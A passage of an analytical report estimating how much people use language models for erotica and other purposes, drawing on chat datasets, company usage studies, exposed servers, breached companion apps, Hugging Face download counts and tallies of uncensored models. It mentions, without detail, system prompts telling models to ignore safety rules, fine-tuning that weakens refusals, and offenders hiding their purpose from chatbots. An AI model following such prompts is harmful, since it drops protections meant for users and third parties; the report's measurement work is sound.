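People sent flagged messages to Llama 2 almost as often as to Vicuna-13B, but Llama 2 gave sexual replies in only 18 of about 30,000 conversations. Both models are open, but Meta had given Llama 2's chat version safety training, while Vicuna had none. So the sexual content in a set of transcripts depends on what the model will write as well as on what people want. Vicuna-33B's total is harder to explain, because the counts include duplicates and a few persistent users could have produced much of it.

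Some of these users were testing the models rather than looking for erotica. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses the 777,453 English conversations in the collection, describes them as evaluation sessions, and finds that explicit and adversarial prompts tend to come early. A user testing whether a new model will refuse sexual requests has a reason to start with one.

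### ChatGPT without an account

WildChat is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. From April 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that Ai2 could collect and publish what they wrote. The first release has about a million conversations from up to spring 2024. WildChat shows what people ask for when a model is free and they don't have to give their names, which is also true of a model on a home computer. But both models are closed, so the collection can't show how people use open ones.

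In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) compared WildChat with the websites that supply much of the text in AI training data. They sorted 100 random conversations by hand to develop a list of uses, then had GPT-4o label 1,000 more. Over 30% of the conversations asked for creative writing, such as stories, poems or roleplay, and 12% were sexual roleplay. Sexual and other sensitive content made up less than 1% of the leading web domains in C4, a widely used training set. News supplied nearly 40% of the text from those domains but was the subject of fewer than 1% of the conversations.

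The gap for sexual content is partly a result of filtering. Developers had tried to remove explicit pages from C4 and the two other training sets in the study, and the web as a whole contains far more pornography. The comparison therefore shows that people were asking for something that developers had mostly taken out. OpenAI had also filtered harmful content from GPT-4's training data, according to its technical report. People still got erotica from OpenAI's models, which suggests that partial filtering, at least, does not prevent models from producing it, although Goedecke thought filtering could.

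Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that people who find a chatbot on a technical website may be unusually interested in testing its limits. A sample of 1,000 also leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points.

In a much larger analysis, *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a word list to rule out English conversations in the first release that were clearly not fiction. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini model to classify the rest, based on up to the first three exchanges of each. Of 573,453 conversations, 34% asked for fiction and 10% were sexually explicit. Nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also fiction. The researchers checked the model against 300 conversations they had labelled themselves. It had found 69% of the explicit ones, and 84% of those it labelled explicit were correct. Adjusting for both kinds of error raises the explicit share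 to about 12%, the same share Longpre and colleagues found for sexual roleplay, though the adjustment is rough because it relies on only 300 conversations.

These are shares of conversations, and a small number of people had most of them. Gupta and colleagues estimated the number of users from internet addresses and similarities between prompts. Two per cent of the fiction users, or about 200 people, had more than 80% of the fiction conversations, an average of at least 770 each. Many of them asked for the same story again and again with small changes. Among the ten most prolific users, 85% of opening prompts were the same as, or nearly the same as, another by the same user.

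When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the fiction share fell from 34% to 7.1%. They did not report how much of that smaller sample was explicit, but if 27% of its fiction was, as in the full set, explicit fiction would make up about 2% of the sample. So it is reasonable to say that a tenth or more of WildChat's English conversations were explicit, but not that a tenth of its users were seeking erotica.

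### How free and anonymous access changes the sample

Ai2 warns that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a service that requires registration. Free access also attracts different people, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that WildChat's users may have included people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. WildChat's page also lacked the usage limits of a normal account, which suited people who wanted hundreds of versions of one story.

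Asking for consent to publish, however, keeps some sensitive conversations out of WildChat, because people with something to hide can decline and leave. Nobody knows how many did, so WildChat could overstate the share of sexual requests among ChatGPT users and still miss some of the most private ones.

Later releases of WildChat need more care. The fullest version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, runs to the end of July 2025 and has 4,743,336 conversations. Its makers removed another 60,854, or 1.3% of the original total, because OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged them for sexual content involving minors. Automatic flags can be wrong, so this is not a count of confirmed cases. Most researchers use a smaller version that anyone can download. It leaves out a further 1.54 million conversations that software had labelled toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative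 LLM Assistants* (2026).

That cut removes about a third of the conversations, including many of the sexual ones, so a researcher looking for erotica in the smaller version would find little of it. The cut also raises the share of everything else. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in 18.4% of the smaller version, but the share in the fuller version would be 12.4% if none of the removed conversations contained code.

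Much of the later material may not come from people typing. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses, and ended their analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of this "non-conversational activity". *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* reports that filtering about a million English conversations for repeated phrases left only 247,830.

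### Newer collections

The main alternative to collecting conversations through a free chatbot is to gather ones that people have shared by public link. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 such conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. A small Llama model sorted each user message into one of 24 topics and matched human labels on 82 of 100 test messages. Averaged across the five services, about 40% of requests were for information and 12% for technical help.

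OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages in ShareChat, compared with 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues argue that ShareChat is more natural because people didn't know a researcher would read what they typed. That is true, but people chose which conversations to publish afterwards, and few would share sexual content they had written. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, warns that comparisons between them also mix differences in model versions with differences in data collection.

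The most recent collection, *sharetrawl*, had 244,484 shared conversations by September 2026, about 30% of them from links that ShareChat had found. Unlike ShareChat, it covers apps from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, three makers of open models. A cheap model screened nearly all the conversations for harmful content, and a stronger one scored those the first picked out. Together they flagged 6.15% of conversations, mostly for misinformation. Only 1,921 (0.8%) had a sexual label, which applies to harmful content and so probably leaves out some ordinary erotica. The collection also excludes material that fails a child-safety screen.

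Kimi and DeepSeek conversations were flagged more often (9.2% and 8.7%) than ChatGPT conversations (4.1%), but Grok, a closed service, had the highest rate at 10.4%. Only 3,264 conversations came from the three makers of open models. These took place in the makers' own apps, which can filter requests, so they don't show what people do with downloaded weights.

The conversations in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset about what users think while talking to models, seem closer to everyday life. Business and finance make up 9.3% of the dataset, travel 9.0%, food 8.4% and relationships 6.2%.

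### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The companies that run closed models have far more conversations than any academic collection. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published *How People Use ChatGPT*, based on about 1.5 million conversations. Games and roleplay made up 0.4% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and programming 4.2%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* notes that the 0.4% could include people who treat ChatGPT as a girlfriend. Roleplay and relationships had these small shares even though about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

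Roleplay makes up only 0.4% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, but that is 10 million messages a day, about four times the number of exchanges in WildChat's first release.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined emotional conversations. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. According to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*, the study covered over 4.5 million conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%.

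The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic reviewed another million conversations in 2026 and found that about 6% asked for personal advice. Relationships accounted for 12% of those requests, or about 0.7% of all conversations. The newer category includes questions about careers and money, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't mean that emotional use doubled.

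Outside researchers can partly check such figures by asking users for their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as OpenAI's, used histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to share. For non-work purposes, they at first used ChatGPT mostly for writing and technical help, and later more for practical guidance and information. People with embarrassing histories may have declined to take part, so the study can't rule out sexual use that the shared histories don't show.

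The shares from the different sources look like this:

| Where the conversations came from | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, sample of 1,000 | Conversations with sexual roleplay | 12% |
| WildChat, English | Sexually explicit conversations | 10% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations flagged as sexual | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT's consumer service | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
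| ChatGPT's consumer service | Messages about games and roleplay | 0.4% |
| Claude | Conversations for companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
| Claude | Conversations with romantic or sexual roleplay | Under 0.1% |

### Why the shares cannot be subtracted

WildChat and ChatGPT both ran OpenAI's models, so open weights can't explain any of the difference between 12% and 0.4%. Most of it must come from who used each service, how they reached it and how the researchers counted. The difference therefore doesn't measure demand that closed services refuse and open models meet.

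The studies also categorise conversations differently. A request to write an erotic story about two pirates counts as explicit in WildChat, but OpenAI's study could have counted it as writing rather than roleplay. Anthropic excluded story-writing and other content creation before it looked for emotional conversations. Gupta and colleagues point out that the two companies' reports don't mention erotica, and suspect the companies included it in a broader category. They see this as a lack of candour, and it may be. Either way, nobody outside the companies can work out the sexual share from the published numbers.

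OpenAI also counted messages, while the others counted conversations. A co-author of its study explained on the blog forklightning that the team classified single messages, with up to ten earlier ones for context, because some people keep one endless conversation about everything. Counting messages should increase roleplay's share. For example, if 1% of conversations were roleplay with 50 messages each, and the rest had 4 messages each, roleplay would make up 11% of messages. OpenAI's figure is low despite this, which is fairly strong evidence that conversational roleplay made up a small share of ChatGPT use.

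Claude conversations are weak evidence of how many people want roleplay from any model, because Claude's rules forbid explicit sexual content and people who want it have good reason to go elsewhere. Character.AI also forbids pornography but is built for roleplay, and *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found that only 5% of the popular characters it examined there had a plainly non-intimate relationship with the user. Roleplay could be rare on general assistants and common on services designed for it. It accounts for 52% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the others because counting tokens gives long stories extra weight.

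### Servers that people left open

None of these collections covers open models running on people's own machines. The security company UpGuard (2025) got a brief look at some of them because their operators had mistakenly left prompts exposed. The program llama.cpp can work as a server that other machines connect to, and it has a debugging feature that shows the prompts it is processing. If the operator turns this on without requiring a password, anyone who finds the server can read the prompts.

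In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers exposed to the internet at any given time, 117 of which displayed prompts. Fifty of those showed a standard test question about quantum physics and 44 had blank prompts. A handful had quizzes, public documents or routine analyses of software flaws. Three had erotic roleplays, each on a different open model, and these were by far the longest prompts. UpGuard found no corporate data.

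Two of the three servers were busy, so UpGuard read their prompts once a minute for 24 hours, without sending the servers any requests. It collected 952 different messages and sorted them into 108 scenarios by their first 100 characters. Five of the scenarios involved children. All were fictional. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, later recorded the case as *Incident 1020* and described "hundreds" of scenarios, but UpGuard counted 108.

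This study found erotica on 3% of the servers that displayed prompts, but on nearly all of those in sustained use. Neither figure is strong evidence about private use. Two servers are too few to estimate how common such scenarios are, and one person could have written all five that involved children. The number of scenarios also suggests that each server was handling requests from several people, perhaps for a small roleplay site, rather than from one person at home.

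Even the number of exposed servers is uncertain. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) used a search engine for internet-connected devices and counted 4,234 llama.cpp servers in April 2025, ten times UpGuard's figure. It also found 6,077 servers running vLLM, which businesses often use. UpGuard didn't look at those, so its sample leans towards hobbyists.

In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, published a larger study, *Silent Brothers*. It worked with the internet-scanning company Censys and logged 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. The 13% that appeared most often accounted for 76% of all sightings.

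At least 201 of the servers, about 0.1%, had a standard prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a minimum because it could see only some prompts. The count also wouldn't include models already trained not to refuse, since they don't need such a prompt. So it doesn't measure how many servers people used for adult content.

About 48% of the servers reported that they could call tools, which means the model could use other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that people are connecting models to larger systems. But many popular models have this ability built in, and a server can report it even if its owner has never connected a tool. The study describes how people set up their servers and includes no conversations, so it doesn't show whether people use local models mostly for work or mostly for sex.

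### Breached companion apps

Break-ins and careless storage at companion apps have exposed far more private material than open servers have. Have I Been Pwned, a site that catalogues stolen data, lists 1.9 million email addresses from a September 2024 breach of Muah.AI, the companion app that used renamed uncensored models. The stolen data also included users' requests for AI-generated images. Many were sexual, and many of those involved children. These image requests are only indirect evidence of what people wrote to the app's language models.

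In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that two other companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left over 43 million messages from about 400,000 users on an unprotected server. It said that hardly any of the content was suitable for work. The leak averages over 100 messages per user and is a larger sample of companion use than any academic collection, but nobody has published a systematic count of its topics. The AI Dungeon leak of 2021 remains more useful for learning what users wrote about, because the researcher who found it counted explicit stories by a stated rule.

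A breach shows only what one app's customers wanted, and some companion apps also run on closed models. The strongest conclusion from the Muah.AI breach is that some people use such services to seek sexual material about children, and that a company with access to their requests did not prevent it.

Exposed servers are unrepresentative in a different way. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so an ordinary home user never appears in a scan. The operators who do appear changed that setting, often to reach the model from elsewhere or share it. Companies with security staff are more likely to notice an exposed server and fix it, which probably makes business use look rarer than it is. Someone who chose a local model to keep erotica private has a strong reason to keep the default setting. These two biases distort the apparent share of erotica in opposite directions,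 and there is no way to tell which is larger.

Server scans are unlikely to establish what people use open-weight models for. UpGuard could read prompts only because some operators had turned on a feature that llama.cpp's documentation strongly advises against using in production. A scan of Ollama servers normally reveals the models and settings but not users' prompts.

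## What downloads and modified models on public hubs show

When people run a model at home, downloading it is often the only publicly visible step. A hub's records therefore cover some of the use that doesn't go through routers. Publishers also describe what their models and programs are for, which gives some idea of purpose without anyone reading a prompt. Neither source shows actual use, because publishers can only describe what they intend, and a computer can download a file that nobody goes on to use.

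### How a hub counts downloads

Hugging Face's download counts measure requests for files, not people, and software makes many of those requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports, for example, that the automated tests for vLLM fetch OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses. A model normally stays on a personal computer after the first download, but a newly rented cloud machine has to fetch it again, as Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The hub also counts downloads by repository, the folder where a publisher keeps a model, and one repository can hold several versions.

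*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal logs to remove some of the repeated downloads. It counts at most one download per user per day and drops models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models had 97.6% of all downloads. For many comparisons, the paper counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models. This rule also excludes real use of old models.

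Removing repeat downloads can lower a model's total a lot. By the hub's public count, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 38.4 million downloads in September 2025, about a year after its release. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which excludes repeats, doesn't place it among the ten most-downloaded new models of roughly that year. The tenth model had 0.8% of downloads. Even if that were a share of all 2.2 billion downloads in the study, Qwen's model would have had under 18 million, so at least half of the downloads in its public count were probably repeats.

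Even these filtered counts don't show how many people use a model. The researchers call download counts proxies for use "at best", but consider them more reliable than OpenRouter's figures because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users. That is a fair reason to use downloads to compare how popular models are, but downloads don't show what people do with the models, which OpenRouter's topic labels are at least meant to show.

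### Which models people download most

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search text by meaning, and it can't hold a conversation. It had 255.4 million downloads in a snapshot of 9 July 2026 described in Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. That was 9.1% of downloads of the 3,000 leading models, which implies a total of about 2.8 billion. The top ten models had 24.8% of the total and the top 100 had 53.4%.

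*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that a different model was the most downloaded on the hub a year earlier. That model detects explicit images, perhaps for content moderation.

Most of the hub's other models get few downloads. Hugging Face reported in its spring review that about half of them had fewer than 200 downloads, and that the top 200 had 49.6% of the total. The 49.6% figure may be a mistake. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which shares several authors with the review, gives the same percentage as the download share of 2,875 models, which are all those that reached the top 200 in any week over five years. A later analysis by Hugging Face found that 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

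In that analysis, which covers January to August 2026, no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. On Vercel's gateway, by contrast, most traffic in November went to models less than two months old. People who rent a model can switch in minutes, while a search tool built in 2022 may keep downloading the same file for years. Download rankings therefore reflect old software at least as much as current choices.

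Models with fewer than 1 billion weights have had 83% of all downloads, The AI Wire reports. In 2025 the mean size of a downloaded model was 20.8 billion weights, but the median was 406 million, because a few very large models raised the mean. A model with 406 million weights takes up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits per weight. According to Hugging Face, people use models of that size for search, tagging and document processing, and models with a few billion weights for coding and reasoning.

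Small models also lead partly because developers publish so many of them. Hugging Face cites a comparison by the ATOM Project, whose *ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open models by downloads and by the number of models that others build from them. Among the ten most popular models in each size range, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with over 100 billion.

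For a sample of the most popular models, paid annotators recorded what each one produces. The table gives the results from *Economies of Open Intelligence* for 2025.

| What the model does | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Generates images | 23.0% |
| Sorts text or turns it into numbers for search | 22.9% |
| Generates text | 20.3% |
| Handles audio | 9.2% |
| Turns images into numbers for search | 6.6% |
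| Generates video or several kinds of output | 5.1% |
| Other or undocumented | 12.8% |

Only about a fifth of the downloads were of models that write text, the kind whose use is in dispute. Search models are mostly components of other software, so their popularity supports the view that open models are working tools. But search models aren't used for roleplay, so their downloads can't show whether people use chat models for roleplay or for work.

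### Models made from other models

Laufer and colleagues collected the descriptions of 1.86 million models on the hub and built a family tree by linking each model to the one its publisher named as its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of these, 18 were direct offspring of IBM's original, five of them fine-tuned models and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

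The whole dataset had 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 of them, or about 21%, the parent was also a fine-tuned model. In about 6%, the parent's parent was fine-tuned too. A few families reached nearly 40 generations, but much more often, many people each adapted the same original model once.

Models derived from other models also account for many downloads. In the annotated sample, *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with extra general training and 4% to compressed copies. Some of these models come from the original developer, since a company's chat model is often a fine-tuned version of its own base model. The share for compressed copies has risen quickly. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models, often as compressed copies, accounted for over 22% of the downloads of models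 released in the year to August 2025. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen had the most derived models, with more than 113,000 by March 2026.

These records are a poor test of Goedecke's claim that erotic roleplay is the main reason people fine-tune small models, because they seldom include a reason. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no model card, the page on which a publisher explains what a model is for. Cards of derived models were about half as long as those of their parents, and about 30% were labelled as automatically generated. The hub's standard labels can show that a model generates text, but not whether it writes contracts or erotica. The family trees also leave out any model whose publisher didn't name a parent.

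Licence terms tend to disappear as well. Google's Gemma licence bans uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms too. Gemma descendants whose licence differed from their parent's most often had one of two standard licences that contain no such ban. Across all model families, 15% of the 320,065 parent and child pairs had different licences. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain some of the changes, since many publishers put little effort into documentation. Either way, a ban on sexual use in the original licence won't reliably reach people who download a derived model.

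### How many uncensored models there are

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of uncensored models. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that such software was on "kind of the black market right now". The public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that the models and the software for making them are on Hugging Face and GitHub. Both are ordinary public sites, so the models on them can be counted.

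The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company's researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. This produced 17,727 candidate models from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers then used GPT-5 to sort these based on their descriptions.

| Category | Repositories |
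|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Models that combine an uncensored model with others | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

Excluding the datasets and false matches leaves 12,182 models, about 0.6% of the more than two million on the hub at the time. The originals came from at least 1,055 publishers, 61% of whom had published only one. Most were fairly small, and 41% of all entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a good home computer.

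Production sped up after November 2025, when new software automated much of the work. Publishers released about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The increase shows how much easier it became to make such a model, but not that more people wanted one, because a single enthusiast could now publish dozens.

The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%. Most of these repositories are based on Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability rather than any particular interest in Chinese models. That explanation is consistent with Qwen's lead in modified models of every kind.

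### Why most of the repositories are copies

Originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, while the remaining originals averaged about two. The 12,182 repositories therefore include many copies of some models, and the number of distinct models is much smaller.

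A few accounts made most of the copies. Three of them published 52%, and the largest alone published 36%. One of the other two describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, so the real concentration may be even higher. Some of these accounts convert models of every kind, mostly automatically, and the largest also takes requests from the public. A copy is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted that particular uncensored model.

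Such profiles can be rough. For one account, 10a Labs lists 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, which is about 1.4%, but gives the share as 6%.

Copies also make uncensored models hard to remove. 10a Labs says that one of the three leading accounts disappeared from the hub after the study, along with its 936 copies, and that these copies persist elsewhere. The company doesn't report how many of them it found elsewhere, or how many people had downloaded them before the account disappeared. Removal probably does little to stop someone determined to get a particular model. It might do more to reduce casual use, because so many of the copies came from so few accounts.

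### What people build with uncensored models

To find out what the models are for, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. It found 44,705 candidates and classified 1,643 of them as applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. The table gives their declared purposes. The figures for general chatbots and document processing are calculated from rounded percentages, and the last row is the remainder.

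| Declared purpose | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | About 608 | 37% |
| Document processing | About 263 | 16% |
| Security tools | 257 | 16% |
| Sexual roleplay | 76 | 5% |
| Sexual stories | 16 | 1% |
| Malware generators | 9 | 1% |
| Coding and other uses | About 414 | 25% |

Sexual applications make up about 6% of the 1,643 applications. They are also less popular than average, with a mean of 3.7 GitHub stars (which users give to bookmark a project), compared with about seven across all the applications. They received around 3% of all stars, and a quarter of those went to a single chatbot.

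These figures are evidence against the idea that uncensored models are mostly for sex, but they could easily understate such use. People can talk about anything with a general uncensored chatbot, including sex, so the 37% may include a lot of erotica. Roleplayers also don't much need a special application, since SillyTavern can connect to almost any model. Someone who uses an uncensored model in SillyTavern and never publishes any code isn't counted, whereas programmers who write security tools are used to sharing code on GitHub.

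10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This label covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a phrase vague enough to include a lawful erotic chatbot. There were only 266 security tools and malware generators in total, so at least 145 of the 411 must have been other types of application. The company doesn't say how many of those were sexual.

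It classed the other 1,232 applications as ambiguous, meaning people could use them for either legitimate or harmful purposes. It reported no category for harmless ones. A document summariser, for example, counts as ambiguous because it uses an uncensored model, though its maker may only have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to summarise a violent court record. So the 25% figure doesn't mean there were three suspicious applications for every malicious one.

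Security tools are hard to judge because professionals test their clients' systems with much the same software that criminals use, and a project's description may not reveal which group it is for. The figures also count published software rather than use, so a malicious program with no users counts as much as a chatbot with thousands.

An automated classifier assigned all of these categories in one pass. Nobody checked a sample by hand, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the classifier was wrong. A 10% error rate, for example, would put about 164 of the 1,643 applications in the wrong category, which is more than the total number of sexual applications. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese results. The study leaves out private projects and other sites.

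One commercial service gives a small hint about demand. Its company paid for an uncensored model, which other people copied 73 times on Hugging Face. The service charges 20 cents per million input tokens for a general uncensored model and 50 cents for one meant for roleplay. The company may expect roleplayers to pay more, or the roleplay model may cost more to run.

### An earlier count and a test of refusals

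Sokhansanj made a similar count in September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The search terms included "roleplay" as well as "uncensored", so the total includes models trained to play characters without deliberately weakening their refusals. No one checked each match for relevance. If 30% were false matches, as in 10a Labs' search, the total would be about 6,000.

Another study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a program trained on known examples to identify about 11,000 uncensored models, according to 10a Labs. The study describes finding such models at scale as the biggest barrier to studying them. The three totals are fairly close, but they don't confirm one another because they cover different periods and follow different rules.

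Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behaved as their names suggested. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply complied. GPT-5's judgments matched his on 99.3% of a sample of 300 replies. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. One ordinary DeepSeek model complied with 39%.

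The modified models clearly refuse less, though they don't comply with everything. The test doesn't show what people want from them. It covered harmful instructions, prejudice, misinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules, but not erotica. Some requests were for things lawful in many countries, such as a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty.

The repositories had 43.1 million downloads between them, not counting the 837 for which Sokhansanj could find no figure. Downloads were even more concentrated than publishing. The top five accounts had 60.6% of them and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The article's summary attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 of them, but the detailed results make clear that it was five.)

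His conclusion that people prefer uncompressed models, partly because these are easier to modify further, looks doubtful. He infers it from his finding that compressed models had only 10.1% of downloads. But a single account, the leading maker of compressed copies in 10a Labs' study, had 21.5% of all downloads. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that he judged compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed, a limitation he acknowledges. Compressed copies are therefore probably more popular than his figures suggest.

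### How they compare with official models

An uncensored model usually has far fewer downloads than the official model it came from. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) gives monthly downloads, recorded on 23 September 2024, for several official models and some of their most popular variants. Sokhansanj more recently compared downloads of all his uncensored repositories with those of one official model.

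| Date | Uncensored | Official | Official downloads per uncensored download |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, one month | One Llama 2 variant: 1,257 | Llama 2 chat model: 627,494 | 499 |
| September 2024, one month | One Gemma 2 variant: 1,187 | Gemma 2 chat model: 364,325 | 307 |
| September 2025, total to date | All tracked repositories: 43.1 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 38.4 million | 0.9 |

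The first two rows exaggerate the gap because each covers only one of many uncensored variants. Hawkins and colleagues also left out compressed copies, which many home users prefer. The third row understates the gap because it compares thousands of repositories with a single official model. Nobody has published a full comparison for 2026, when the number of uncensored models was growing much faster.

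Modified models of any kind normally get far fewer downloads than the originals. A Chinese-language version of Llama 3.1 had about 1% as many downloads as the official model, and a German one had 0.2%. The uncensored variants of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had 0.2% and 0.3% of their official models' downloads. So in 2024 an uncensored variant could be about as popular as a version for another major language.

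The ratios also don't measure how many people use official models relative to modified ones. Automated tests and cloud machines probably inflate the download counts of official models more than those of modified models, which makes official models look more popular than they are. But hosts also download official models very few times and serve them to large numbers of people, which has the opposite effect.

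Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, about 2% of the 2.2 billion total downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, whose data end within weeks of his. If models that write text made up a fifth of all downloads, as they did in 2025, uncensored models would account for about 10% of text-model downloads. This is a rough ceiling, and the true share is probably lower, because his total includes repeated downloads and the paper's excludes many of them.

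Even a complete count of models labelled uncensored would miss others with weakened safety training. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the official Gemma 2 model on 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. When they gave it prompts that mostly invited abuse, the share of abusive replies rose from 0.6% to 6.0%. The deliberately uncensored Gemma 2 variant gave abusive replies only 0.8% of the time. A model's name was a poor guide to its behaviour in this test, although being abusive is different from refusing fewer requests.

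The number of uncensored models is an even poorer guide to how many people want roleplay. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Yet roleplay made up about half of OpenRouter's open-model traffic that year. Most of those roleplayers must have been using models that nobody had labelled uncensored.

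## The case for safeguards against the most common harms

A rule against models labelled "uncensored" would miss most of the roleplay on OpenRouter, including any that is harmful. Some people therefore want safeguards based on what users do, whichever model they use. They point out that sexual images of real children, fake nudes of classmates and chatbots that flirt with teenagers already exist. Police or parents can often name the victims. Researchers can also count many of these harms, at least roughly, so a regulator can see whether a rule has worked and change it if it hasn't.

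This view prioritizes the most common harms rather than the most common uses. Coding agents process far more tokens than companion apps, but a teenager is much more likely to come to harm from a companion app. But the case is stronger for some harms than for others, and much of the best evidence concerns image models or closed chatbots rather than open-weight language models.

### Sexual content about children

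The most careful counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts are legally allowed to view it. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that they assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

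The combined total rose by only 14%, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If that total includes the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video, or the analysts may have searched in different places. The charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The figures show that a lot of this material exists, but they are not a reliable measure of how fast it is growing.

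Many of the victims are real. In December 2025, the analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims or child actors. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, mentions a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. Offenders make such models by fine-tuning an ordinary image model on pictures of the child, so someone whose abuse ended years ago can become the subject of new images.

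Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI abuse material. Offenders on some forums warn one another against cloud services, which could keep records and identify them. But these tools are image and video models, so better safeguards on a language model such as Qwen or DeepSeek would hardly affect the making of this material.

Language models are involved less directly. The charity's analysts found offenders asking closed chatbots for help installing open image generators while hiding their purpose. Some people also use language models for sexual roleplay about children, but the charity doesn't count text because its remit covers only images.

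Graphika, a company that studies online networks, came closest to counting such roleplay in *Character Flaws*. It searched five character sites for chatbots active at the end of January 2025 and found more than 10,000 whose labels described sexualised minors or roleplay about them, nearly all on Chub.

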